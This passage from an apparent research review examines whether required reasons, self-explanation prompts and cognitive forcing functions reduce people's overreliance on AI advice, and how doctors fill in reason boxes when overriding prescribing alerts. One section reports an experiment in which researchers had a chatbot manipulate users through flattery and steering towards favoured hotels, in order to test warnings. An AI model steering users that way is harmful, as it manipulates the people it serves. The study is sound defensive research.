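Required reasons have also improved decisions in work that involves no AI advice. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) paid Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search topic. In one version of the task workers gave only their judgement, while in the other they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support it. The researchers collected five judgements on each of 700 pages for each version and compared them with trusted judgements from an existing collection.

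In a study by Kutlu and colleagues, a single worker's judgement was right 65% of the time without an excerpt and 80% of the time when the worker had to supply one. The researchers got this improvement without using the excerpts. Workers also agreed with one another more when they had to supply excerpts. The requirement added little time once workers were used to it. Those who had completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without.

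Survey researchers would expect these workers, who did small jobs for five cents each, to satisfice. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues suggested two reasons why the requirement might work on them in *Why Is That Relevant?*, the first report of the experiment. Finding a believable excerpt to support a random answer takes at least as much effort as doing the job honestly, so answering at random no longer saves effort. And because anyone can check an excerpt against the page, a careless worker may fear getting caught, even if nobody checks. Neither explanation assumes that workers want to think harder. The accuracy figures fit both explanations, but the experiment didn't test either directly.

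The two versions may not have attracted the same workers. Both paid the same, and Kutlu and colleagues note that people who expected the excerpts to take longer may have avoided the task, abandoned it or rushed. If careless workers avoided or abandoned the excerpt version, its accuracy would rise without anyone thinking more. Experience didn't explain the gap in the surviving 43% of the data, where newcomers improved from 61.5% to 74.7% and experienced workers from 63% to 78.5%. But this check doesn't rule out a difference in carelessness, because experienced workers can be careless too. The classroom experiment is stronger on this point, because only one of the 65 students assigned to write reasons failed to finish.

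An excerpt also differs from the free text that most reason boxes ask for, and free text has a weaker record in crowd work. Kutlu and colleagues describe three earlier studies. Alonso found in 2009 that many workers submitted unhelpful text when comments were compulsory, and made them optional again. Chang and colleagues found in 2017 that asking for written justifications did not improve accuracy unless other workers then used them. Drapeau and colleagues reported in 2016 that accuracy rose when workers justified an answer and then reconsidered it after seeing an opposing argument, but that spending the same money on more workers raised it further. The students' free-text reasons did better than these studies would suggest, perhaps because the students were judging advice on their own work, or because they couldn't quit the task.

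A decision tool could also require an excerpt. Instead of typing "looks fine", the claims handler would have to paste the sentence of the policy that settles the claim, so she would have to open the policy. Pasting from the AI's recommendation wouldn't count. The software could check that the sentence came from the policy, but not that it was the right one.

A single quotation can't justify every kind of decision. Kutlu and colleagues ran into this problem with irrelevant pages, because one relevant passage is enough to show that a page is relevant, but one irrelevant passage doesn't show that the rest of the page is irrelevant too. Similarly, the handler can quote the flood exclusion to refuse a claim, but when she wants to pay one, no single sentence shows that nothing in the policy excludes it. Requiring quotations only for refusals would avoid this problem, but it would give her an incentive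 to pay claims to save herself the trouble of finding a quotation. Kutlu and colleagues decided against the equivalent rule for their task because workers might choose "not relevant" for the same reason.

Excerpts can also help a second person. In another version of the task, reviewers saw the first worker's judgement and excerpt, then explained in their own words why they agreed or disagreed. In a pilot, one worker had marked a page as probably not relevant to someone who wanted to adopt a dog, and had quoted a line from an animal sanctuary that mostly offered pigs. The reviewer immediately understood his reasoning and agreed, but noted that the page did mention dogs. Adding one reviewer brought accuracy to 85%, and adding four brought it to 96%. Kutlu and colleagues report that the reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors without introducing any new ones.

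Much like users of an AI decision tool, the reviewers judged a recommendation that came with a justification and wrote a reason for accepting or rejecting it. They did this well, but Kutlu and colleagues had no group that made the same decisions without writing anything, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the written reasons contributed.

### Explaining in order to learn

Tao and colleagues based their prompt partly on research into self-explanation, in which teachers or software ask learners to explain the material to themselves. In theory, a student who tries to explain why a step in a proof follows will notice if she doesn't know. Aleven and Koedinger (2002), in *An Effective Metacognitive Strategy*, brought self-explanation into ordinary classrooms with a Cognitive Tutor, a program that guides students as they solve problems. In two experiments, they compared students who explained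 their steps with students who didn't. Later researchers count this work as a success for self-explanation in geometry, but similar prompts in software for teaching English grammar gave no advantage over practice without them.

In 2018 Bisra and colleagues combined 69 comparisons between learners who received self-explanation prompts and learners who didn't. Prompted learners scored 0.55 of a standard deviation higher on average, so a typical prompted learner would do better than about 71% of those without prompts. The explanations were usually written, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society.

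The results varied with what the prompt asked for. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary of the meta-analysis for teachers, gives the average effects:

| What the prompt asked for | Average effect (standard deviations) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the concepts involved | 0.87 | 13 |
| Explain | 0.68 | 12 |
| Justify for someone else | 0.43 | 8 |
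| Justify | 0.42 | 20 |
| Reflect on one's own thinking | 0.19 | 3 |

Prompts to justify, which are the closest to a reason box, helped less than prompts to work out what the material meant. This suggests that "Why did you accept this?" may be a weaker question than "What does this clause cover?" The evidence isn't firm, because the studies also differed in subject matter, learners and tests.

In the meta-analysis, prompts about the learner's own thinking (bottom row) had the smallest average effect in the table, and it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This weakens the case for one of Tao and colleagues' recommendations, which is to add prompts that make students monitor their own evaluation, for example by asking what evidence they should look for before accepting a suggestion. Three comparisons are too few to settle the question, and the prompts Tao and colleagues have in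 mind are more specific than a general request to reflect. Still, designers have little evidence that such questions would make up for a weak reason box. The evidence for menus of stock reasons is also thin, since learners chose an explanation from a list in only two comparisons, and the small average effect (0.24) could be due to chance.

All these numbers are also hard to apply because learning differs from deciding. A textbook's worked example is normally correct, so a student who explains it learns by working out why it's right. A claims handler who approaches a flawed recommendation the same way may well come up with a reason to think it's right. Several of Tao and colleagues' students did this when they explained how an irrelevant data source would strengthen their proposals. The self-explanation studies also measured what people had learned by the end, and a handler can learn a lot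 about insurance from explaining her decisions while still paying a claim by mistake.

### Reflective prompts in AI tools

Some instructors in Australia already make students log their decisions on AI output and justify each one in 50 to 75 words, according to a 2026 *Times Higher Education* article cited by Tao and colleagues. Tao and colleagues knew of only one earlier test of such justifications in writing classes, a 2026 study by Alshehri and colleagues. Students in that study logged their prompts, the AI's output, their decisions and their reasons. Their writing became more fluent, and they rated their own critical thinking more highly. But they were also learning a whole method for working with AI, so it's impossible to tell how much the written reasons contributed. The study also didn't measure whether students rejected bad suggestions.

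Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tried to make people reflect without asking them to justify anything. Their writing program shows users, as they type, how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion. Four students used it while thinking aloud, and seemed to become more aware of how much they were taking from the AI. The study had only four participants and no comparison group, so it is little more than a reason to run an experiment. Awareness is also different from judgement, since a writer may know that half her paragraph came from the AI and not know whether it's true.

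An earlier stage of the same project is more directly relevant to reason boxes. Welzel and Vincent piloted their main study, which compared writing with and without AI help, on five people. The tasks had time limits, and the instructions used words like "brief" and "short". People gave short, shallow answers, including when they reflected on their own use of the AI. The researchers then removed the time limits and those words, and added a small bonus to encourage fuller reflections. Because they made these changes together, we can't tell which of them mattered. But Tao and colleagues had also asked their students for a *brief* reason, and some of the students who wrote those two-word entries may have thought that was what they had been asked for.

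## Do cognitive forcing functions make people think?

Experiments on cognitive forcing functions can help show whether the students in Tao and colleagues' study chose better because they wrote reasons or because they spent longer on the advice. If a pause or a forced guess improves decisions as much as a written reason does, the reason box may have worked because it interrupted the students.

### How forcing functions are meant to work

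Cognitive forcing functions come from medicine. Doctors who misdiagnose often have all the knowledge they need but put the facts together badly or fall for a bias, such as sticking with the first diagnosis that came to mind. Hospitals can teach doctors about these errors in advance, or interrupt them at the moment of decision with a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out", or a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites research in which such interruptions improved diagnosis more than teaching did.

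Researchers adapted cognitive forcing functions to AI tools by making users answer first, making them wait, or hiding the advice until they ask for it. Others have since tried partial explanations, which leave out some of the AI's reasoning for the user to complete.

| Version | In the claims handler's tool | Why it might make her think | Easiest way past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | She enters "pay" or "refuse" before seeing the AI's verdict | She starts from her own view, and may want to know why the AI disagrees | Guess |
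| Wait | The recommendation appears after 30 seconds | She may form a view in the meantime and check the AI's explanation against it | Look at her phone |
| On request | The recommendation stays hidden until she clicks a button | People can resist advice they didn't ask for, and may read it more closely if they did | Click straight away |
| Partial explanation | The AI cites an exclusion but not how it applies to the claim | She has to work out the missing step | Accept without working it out |

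*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats forcing functions as a change in the effort required of the user. A claims handler who could once accept a recommendation in one click now has to spend half a minute or enter a verdict anyway, so thinking about the claim adds little effort.

### The 2021 meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people on Mechanical Turk and showed them photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so someone guessing would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both right about 1% of the time.

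The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had missed the main source of carbohydrate in the picture. For example, it might overlook the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli. In one set-up, participants worked without the AI. In another, they immediately saw its suggestion with a plain explanation. Three more set-ups each used one of the first three forcing functions in the table, with the same explanations. Each participant tried two set-ups, with twelve scored meals in each. The researchers picked the two at random from these five and three others whose results the paper doesn't report.

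The researchers excluded 12 people who had used only the unreported set-ups and 49 who had kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Those 49 got nothing right and were probably the closest in the sample to Krosnick's strong satisficers. The results therefore describe only the remaining 199 people, who were at least looking at the pictures.

These are the results for meals where the AI was wrong:

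| | No AI | Plain explanation | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step: correct | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| First step: followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| First step: made another mistake | – | 27% | 26% |
| Full decision: correct | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Full decision: followed the AI | – | 30% | 26% |

On the first step, forcing functions reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points and other mistakes hardly changed, so the people who stopped following the AI mostly found the right ingredient. If they had just become suspicious and picked something else from the list, other mistakes should have risen. At least some of them must have looked at the plate and thought about it. However, people with no AI did much better than either group with AI, and forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. On the full decision, the rise in correct answers was statistically significant,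 but the small drop in overreliance could be due to chance.

Across all the meals, forcing made no detectable difference. Participants got the first step right 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with plain explanations, and the full decision right 33% and 35% of the time. If forcing helped when the AI was wrong but not overall, it must have hurt a little when the AI was right. A quarter of the meals came with wrong advice, so the averages imply that first-step accuracy on the rest was about 67% with forcing and 72% with plain explanations.

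This corresponds to a rise from about 0.2 to 0.5 in d-prime, which measures how well people tell sound advice from flawed advice. The students who wrote reasons went from 0.5 to 1.3, but their task was so different that comparing the two results shows little about which method is better. These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages.

The value of such an improvement depends on how often the AI is wrong. In this experiment, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. If the AI were wrong on only 5 of every 100 meals and people responded the same way, forcing would add about one correct answer per hundred and lose nearly five. The handler's employer would have a similar problem with an accurate system, unless a wrong payment cost far more than a wrong refusal.

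The three forcing functions didn't differ significantly from one another, so it isn't clear that having to commit to an answer did any more than waiting. None of them required users to give a reason, so Buçinca and colleagues tested the effect of interrupting users, not of asking them to reason. Later papers sometimes describe the experiment as though it had included a reasoning prompt. For example, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write that it required users to consider why the AI might be wrong, which would have made it a fairly direct test of such a prompt.

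### Who benefits

Participants also answered four questions that measured their need for cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues split them at the median and compared the two halves. These are again the results for meals where the AI was wrong:

| | High need for cognition: plain | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: plain | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
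| Full decision: correct | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| First step: correct | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| First step: followed the AI | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |

Only the high-scoring half of participants improved significantly on the full decision, although both halves improved significantly, and by similar amounts, on the easier first step. The paper concludes that cognitive forcing mostly benefits people who already like to think, and so may widen the gap between them and everyone else.

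This conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because a significant gain in one half and a non-significant gain in the other don't establish that the halves differ. On the full decision, the high scorers gained 9 points and the low scorers 3. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time if forcing helped both halves equally. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites some support from a different field, a study of 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition.

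Krosnick counted need for cognition as part of motivation, so under satisficing theory we would expect more careless answers from people who score low on it. The low scorers were less accurate over all the meals (23% on the full decision, compared with 44% for the high scorers), which partly fits that expectation. But with plain explanations, they followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often than the high scorers did. They were no better at finding the right ingredient, because they made more mistakes of their own. How often people follow an AI's wrong suggestions is therefore a poor measure of low effort when they can easily be wrong in other ways.

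The theory also implies that the people who least enjoy thinking should have gained most from forcing, if forcing doubles everyone's motivation, but there is no sign that they did. With a difficulty of 4, an ability of 2 and all the weights set to 1, Krosnick's formula gives a ratio of 2 for someone whose motivation is 1, and a ratio of 1 for someone whose motivation is 2. Doubling their motivation lowers the first person's ratio by 1 and the second person's by only 0.5.

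A more natural reading is that forcing gives people a chance to think but doesn't make them want to. Someone who enjoys puzzles will use a thirty-second wait to study the plate, while someone who doesn't will just let the time pass. Ability may matter too. The high scorers were better at the task, and extra time won't help someone find a good substitute for rice if they don't know which foods are low in carbohydrate.

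### Signs of real engagement

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing functions that were closer to a reasoning prompt. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article or analyzing product reviews. For each task, the AI produced a plan and then a draft based on it. The researchers had planted an error, such as a missing or irrelevant step, in three of the five plans, and each error carried over into the draft.

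One group had to identify what the AI had assumed in choosing a step in the plan, by picking from a list or typing their own answer. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work and could earn a bonus if it was good. Ghosh and colleagues counted a participant as overrelying if the feedback accepted work that contained a planted error.

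Few participants seem to have entered whatever would get them past the question. Those who had to look for assumptions only had to answer about one step, but on average they answered about several. Those who had to choose a critical step mostly chose sensible ones. In separate interviews with 12 people, the researchers watched participants go back to source material they had skimmed or ignored. One participant had no idea how to start checking a draft until the question about assumptions led them to a step that relied on information the AI didn't have.

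The effect on participants' judgement is less clear. The group that looked for assumptions missed significantly fewer errors than the group that imagined a step failing, but no group differed significantly from the control group. The paper's headline finding, that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", is therefore a comparison with another forcing function. The control group also had to write feedback, so the experiment tested whether forcing functions add anything to a writing requirement. If that requirement had already made people look for errors, the forcing functions could add less.

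A second analysis in the same paper conflicts with the first. Ghosh and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and tasks. In this model, the odds of giving accurate feedback were about 55% lower for people who looked for assumptions than for the control group, although they were the most accurate group in the raw results. The model reverses the raw order of all four groups and also gives higher accuracy on the tasks with errors, where raw accuracy was lower. This pattern suggests that accurate and inaccurate answers may have been swapped in the model. If they were, the result would be good evidence for looking for assumptions, because it would mean that doing so roughly halved the odds of inaccurate feedback rather than the odds of accurate feedback.

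Dropout is another problem. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation, but 60 finished in the control group and only 45 in the group that looked for assumptions. If the people who least wanted to answer the questions left, those who stayed would look more engaged even if the questions had no effect. The crowd work study by Kutlu and colleagues has the same weakness, because people who disliked finding excerpts could avoid the task.

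Partial explanations have a more mixed record. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which people followed wrong AI answers less often when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and less often still when they saw the complete solution. This makes sense if people reject bad advice mainly when it's easy to check. For example, a user who sees every step of the AI's route across a map can spot the wrong turn, but if half the steps are missing, she has to plan the route herself first. Leaving out part of an explanation may make the user work harder, but some of that work goes into replacing information she could have used to check the advice.

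Asking a question may be a better way for an AI to withhold information. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people judged claims better when an AI presented its assessment as a question than when it gave a causal explanation or no feedback.

### Would a pause be enough?

Waiting is the clearest test of whether time alone helps, because the user doesn't have to do anything. The evidence is thin but moderately encouraging. The wait was one of three designs that together improved accuracy in the meal experiment. Buçinca and colleagues included it because earlier research had found that users were more accurate when the algorithm was slower. In computer security, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, warnings that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision.

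The timing of a pause may matter as much as its length. In the meal experiment, people waited before they saw the AI's suggestion, with only the meal to look at. A careful participant could use the time to pick an ingredient, which is close to answering first. If the pause came after the recommendation, the claims handler would look at the word "pay" for thirty seconds and might spend the time thinking of reasons to agree. The students in Tao and colleagues' experiment spent an extra 22 seconds per suggestion with the AI's advice in front of them and still improved. This may mean they were doing more than waiting, but neither experiment compared an early pause with a late one.

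A more purposeful kind of pause makes people read the evidence first. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested this with 34 IBM employees, who wrote replies to questions about company policy, such as whether a staff member could put a private hotel booking on the company credit card. Each employee answered eight questions, with a reference document and an AI-suggested reply for each. Half of the suggested replies contained false information. Some employees had to read the document before they saw the rest of the task, while others wrote their own reply first or saw the relevant passages of the document highlighted. Each employee used the assigned feature on only half of the questions.

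None of the features significantly changed how often people used the AI's false information. The researchers also scored each reply on faithfulness to the document, accuracy and completeness, and replies written with a feature were not significantly better. The researchers list improved quality among the paper's contributions, but a difference at least as large as the one they found would arise about 8% of the time if the features had no effect.

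However, the features had little room to help because the employees were already good at telling sound advice from false. They used the AI's text in about 92% of their replies when it was sound and 13% when it was false. They were far better at telling the two apart than the people in the meal experiment, probably because they had the right document in front of them and had been told to check it.

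### When forcing has no effect, or backfires

Some of the IBM employees made errors that no pause would have prevented. When the AI wrongly said that the company card was fine for a private hotel booking, one employee repeated this and then added, correctly, that staff should use their own card. The employee apparently had the right answer and included the AI's too. Another employee, who had to answer before seeing the AI's reply, wrote that they didn't have the information, then submitted something very close to the AI's false reply after seeing it. Requiring users to answer first doesn't help much if they drop their answer as soon as the AI disagrees.

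There is weaker evidence that forced effort can make people lazier afterwards. The employees who had to write their own replies to some questions used the AI's text in 61% of their other replies, compared with 42% among those given the highlighting feature. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people were making up for the extra work. With so few participants, the gap could easily be chance (they put the probability at about 9%), but the possible effect matters for any tool that interrupts only some decisions. A handler who has to write a full assessment of every tenth claim may compensate by putting less effort into the other nine. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give to chatbots, also mentions research in which forcing functions made people defer to a machine more.

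Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran the test closest to a reason box. Their program, AI Watchdog, monitors chatbot conversations and warns users about manipulation, such as flattery or favouritism towards a brand. In a preregistered experiment, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer them at ten points. For example, it might praise one hotel warmly and barely describe a cheaper, better-rated one.

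When the program detected manipulation, an animated dog barked and the user saw a prompt to reflect. One group could dismiss the prompt, while another had to type a reply before going on. Two other groups read about manipulation beforehand, and one of them also had to write an example of a manipulative message.

| Group | Went along with the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% |
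| Same warning, written reply required | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss had a significant effect. The researchers had predicted that the compulsory written reply would work best, but that group's result was about halfway between the other two and not significantly different from either. The written reply may have had no effect, weakened the warning, or had a benefit too small to detect with 150 people. Neither group that read about manipulation beforehand did significantly better than the group with no warning.

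The people planning a trip may have differed from Tao and colleagues' students, whose choices improved when they had to write, because the two groups were writing about different things. The students had to justify a decision, which gave them some reason to think about whether it was right. The trip planners had to answer a warning before making a choice. Once they had typed something, they may have felt that they had dealt with the warning and could go back to planning.

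The warning's success also calls for caution because the compliance figures cover only choices where the chatbot was steering people. They don't show whether people who saw the warning also rejected more of the chatbot's good suggestions. Some of the steered suggestions may themselves have been sensible, since a good suggestion can follow a compliment. People also had a button for reporting manipulation, but 80% never used it when they should have. The warning changed what people chose, but there is little evidence that it made them better at recognizing manipulation.

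### Do people dislike being forced?

The meal experiment has a reputation for showing that people dislike the designs that help them most. *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, says the participants "disliked the automated interventions". Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, says that they preferred forcing functions least.

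The ratings themselves differed only slightly. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 with plain explanations, and their trust in it at 3.72 and 3.91. Both differences could be due to chance. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but no more difficult to work with. They least liked having no AI at all (3.13).

The evidence for a trade-off is mostly a correlation. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse with it. But people who trust an AI are more likely to follow its wrong advice whatever the design, so this correlation could appear even if forcing had no effect on how much people liked the system.

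The dislike was clearer among participants with a high need for cognition, meaning people who enjoy thinking. They trusted the forcing designs significantly less than plain explanations and liked them less, while low scorers rated the two about the same. This pattern is hard to explain by laziness. The high scorers may have resented an interruption to thinking they were already doing, or lost trust in the AI because they caught its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that designers might use stricter forcing functions for people who don't enjoy thinking, since these people would benefit and don't seem to mind.

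In later studies, people's reactions depended on what they had to do. The IBM employees complained that writing their own reply first was more work, and one said it's always easier to edit someone else's text than to start from nothing. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in overall mental workload between any of their groups, and only one of the 12 people they interviewed preferred having no forcing function. But these people had agreed to spend a paid hour trying the designs, which is very different from having to use one on every file. Their online participants rated the two exercises combined as the most helpful, although the combination didn't make them significantly more accurate than either exercise alone.

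Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted in the *Communications of the ACM* article, expects professionals in medicine or law to be more willing to accept such friction, while consumers will usually abandon a system that makes them think. The experiments here can't test this opinion. Professionals may also tolerate a tool because their employer requires it, without thinking when it interrupts them.

Miller would avoid the problem by removing the recommendation. In his proposal, the handler suggests a decision and the tool gives her evidence for and against it, so she has no recommendation to accept without thinking. He described two imaginary friends to an audience of more than a hundred people, one who always says what to do and another who questions your plan, and all but three preferred the second. However, such a friend is easier to prefer in a lecture than at the end of a day with forty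 claims. Miller recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where people have time to explore their options. He also warns against assuming that slow thinking is always better than intuition.

A designer who wants to keep the recommendation could interrupt people less often. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing functions only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Their experimental results support this, since forcing would have improved accuracy on the first step only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. Those cases are difficult to pick, however. Ashktorab and colleagues would interrupt people when the AI isn't highly confident, which is easy to program if the system's confidence is a good guide to its errors. If it isn't, the handler would not be interrupted when the AI was confidently wrong.

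## Do professionals give real reasons when software demands them?

Since at least the early 2000s, hospitals have used prescribing software that makes doctors give reasons for ignoring its warnings. These reasons form the largest record outside experiments of what professionals enter when software requires an explanation. An alert appears when a doctor orders a drug that the patient is allergic to, that is similar to one the patient already takes, or that interacts with another of the patient's drugs. To keep the order, the doctor has to enter a reason for overriding the alert, usually from a menu.

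Most of these systems follow fixed rules, such as "warn if these two drugs appear together", rather than using AI, so they provide limited evidence about AI tools. When the alert appears, the doctor has already decided what to prescribe, so she is defending her own choice, while a claims handler is judging a recommendation. Unlike an AI's recommendations, which vary from case to case, a fixed rule's warning is the same every time, so the doctor can learn that a particular alert is never worth reading. The hospital studies also had no group of doctors who saw the same alerts without having to give a reason, so they show what doctors enter but not whether entering it changes what they prescribe.

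### What doctors enter

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 31 months of records from two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The software produced 4.4 million alerts, and doctors overrode 95.2% of them. For each override, they had to pick a reason from a menu and could then add their own words.

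Doctors chose "no overridden reason selected" from the menu for 37.7% of the alerts they overrode. For another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why they overrode the alert. They typed their own response in 0.3% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". A few were informative, including one in which the doctor explained that a patient was struggling with refills due at different times and so had received all the prescriptions that day.

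*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found much tidier records at a 326-bed hospital in Medina. Doctors there overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings about interacting drugs and gave a reason for all but 13% of the overrides. For 86%, they said that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose, or that the patient had already tolerated the combination. These reasons are more specific than "physician approved override", but a more specific menu would produce more specific entries even if doctors clicked without reading it.

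In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) checked such reasons against patients' notes to see whether they were true. They studied primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The hospitals had already removed many unimportant warnings, and doctors and other prescribers overrode about 60% of the remaining interaction alerts. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, 496 in all, so their figures describe heavy overriders rather than typical prescribers.

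These prescribers had to choose a reason, and anyone who chose "other" was supposed to explain it. They chose "other" for 98 of the 496 overrides but explained it only 18 times, so 3.6% of overrides included free text. The researchers judged 158 overrides (32%) inappropriate, although the paper describes this as "over one third".

The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended". Prescribers gave it for 121 of the overrides that the researchers considered appropriate, but someone ordered the recommended test in time for only 43 of these (35.5%). The missing tests don't prove that prescribers clicked without thinking, since some may have meant to order the test and forgotten. But "will monitor" is the kind of defensible answer that Krosnick's strong satisficer looks for.

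Doctors wrote more in response to an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease, described in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The alert recommended starting or increasing a drug, and to close it, doctors had to accept the advice, postpone it or give a reason. They overrode it 742 times out of 1,243 and wrote 98 comments, about 13 for every 100 overrides. Many were short but clearly about the patient, such as "home BP excellent" or "angioedema to ACE!" (a dangerous swelling that the recommended type of drug can cause). One comment was only "x". In another, written in capitals, a doctor demanded the removal of an alert that stopped them from starting a visit.

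| | Alerts overridden | Two commonest menu choices, as a share of overrides | Overrides with free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh (Alsaidan and colleagues) | 95% | "Physician approved override" (43%), "no overridden reason selected" (38%) | 0.3% |
| Medina (Alanazi and colleagues) | 92% | "Will monitor" (33%), "will adjust the dose" (27%) | Under 1% |
| Harvard-linked practices (Slight and colleagues) | 60% | "Will monitor" (44%), "other" (20%) | 3.6% |
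| Kidney-disease alert (Samal and colleagues) | 60% | "Will repeat the blood pressure measurement" (38%), "will review chart" (25%) | About 13% |

Doctors wrote the most about an alert that appeared 1,243 times in a year, and the least in the hospitals with 4.4 million alerts. This may be because people explain themselves more when software interrupts them less, but the settings differ in too many other ways to be sure.

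### Is this satisficing?

The doctor who typed "CCCC" into the box for reasons may still have thought carefully about her main answer, the decision to keep the order, even though the typed entry looks like strong satisficing.

A doctor in Riyadh who prescribed nine milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, had to combine tablets of different strengths, which could trigger several warnings that she had ordered the same drug twice. She would know at a glance that the warnings were irrelevant, so her decision to override them would be sound even if she typed "CCCC" as the reason and left a bad record of it. Warnings about duplicate drugs made up 80% of alerts in the two hospitals. If doctors had spent ten seconds giving a real reason for every alert they overrode, it would have taken them nearly 12,000 hours.

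Two pharmacists checked 307 of the Riyadh overrides against the patients' records and judged 79.5% of them appropriate. They had sampled roughly equal numbers of most types of alert, so duplicate warnings, which were common on the wards, were heavily underrepresented. Weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it raises the figure to about 87%. On that estimate, a doctor who had dismissed all these alerts unread would have been right about seven times out of eight. The estimate is fragile because it depends heavily on just 37 duplicate warnings. In the study's pilot, when the researchers were still developing their criteria, they judged only 59% of 92 overrides appropriate.

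Results vary just as much between hospitals. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, including the one by Slight and colleagues. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and assessors considered between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. For drug interactions alone, that share ranged from 0% to 95%. Some of this variation reflects how useful the alerts were, and some must reflect how strict the assessors were. The assessors considered the doctor's stated reason along with the notes, so a poorly stated reason could count against a good decision.

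The check by Slight and colleagues shows that an auditor who read only the entries would have criticized the wrong prescribers. In 80 cases, prescribers chose "other" and left the explanation blank, but the researchers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of them (87.5%), often that the patient had taken both drugs before. Most of the promises to monitor, however, were not followed by an order for the right test within a few weeks. This comparison is a little unfair, because finding a possible reason afterwards is an easier standard to meet than ordering the right test in time.

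The argument that doctors make sound decisions even when they enter empty reasons is weaker for allergy warnings. In Riyadh, the pharmacists judged only 23 of 37 overrides of ordinary drug-allergy alerts appropriate, and 16 of 37 overrides of a separate alert about new allergies. Doctors did treat some alerts differently, overriding 49% of the new-allergy alerts and 95% of the duplicate warnings. But they overrode 91% of the ordinary allergy alerts, nearly the same rate as for duplicates, although the pharmacists judged the allergy overrides inappropriate much more often.

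Satisficing theory can explain the poor entries without assuming careless prescribing. Prescribers are likely to have little motivation to fill in the box, because they have already made the decision and the entry probably has no consequence. The task can also be unclear. In *Utilizing a Human–Computer Interaction Approach*, a study of alerts about how patients' genes affect their response to drugs, one doctor wasn't sure what comment to enter, and another couldn't see why a comment was necessary after choosing a reason from the menu. Krosnick would count this confusion as task difficulty, and a designer could reduce it by asking a clearer question.

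### Alert fatigue and repetition

Alert fatigue occurs when people see so many warnings that they stop responding properly to them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible causes in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One is cognitive overload, where doctors get too many warnings to sort the useful ones from the rest. The other is desensitization, where doctors respond less to a warning each time they see it, even if there are few others. A hospital with an overload problem should remove useless alerts, while one with a desensitization problem might do better to change how its alerts look.

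Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. If that effect compounds, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients and visits made no detectable difference to acceptance, so being busy didn't explain the declines by itself.

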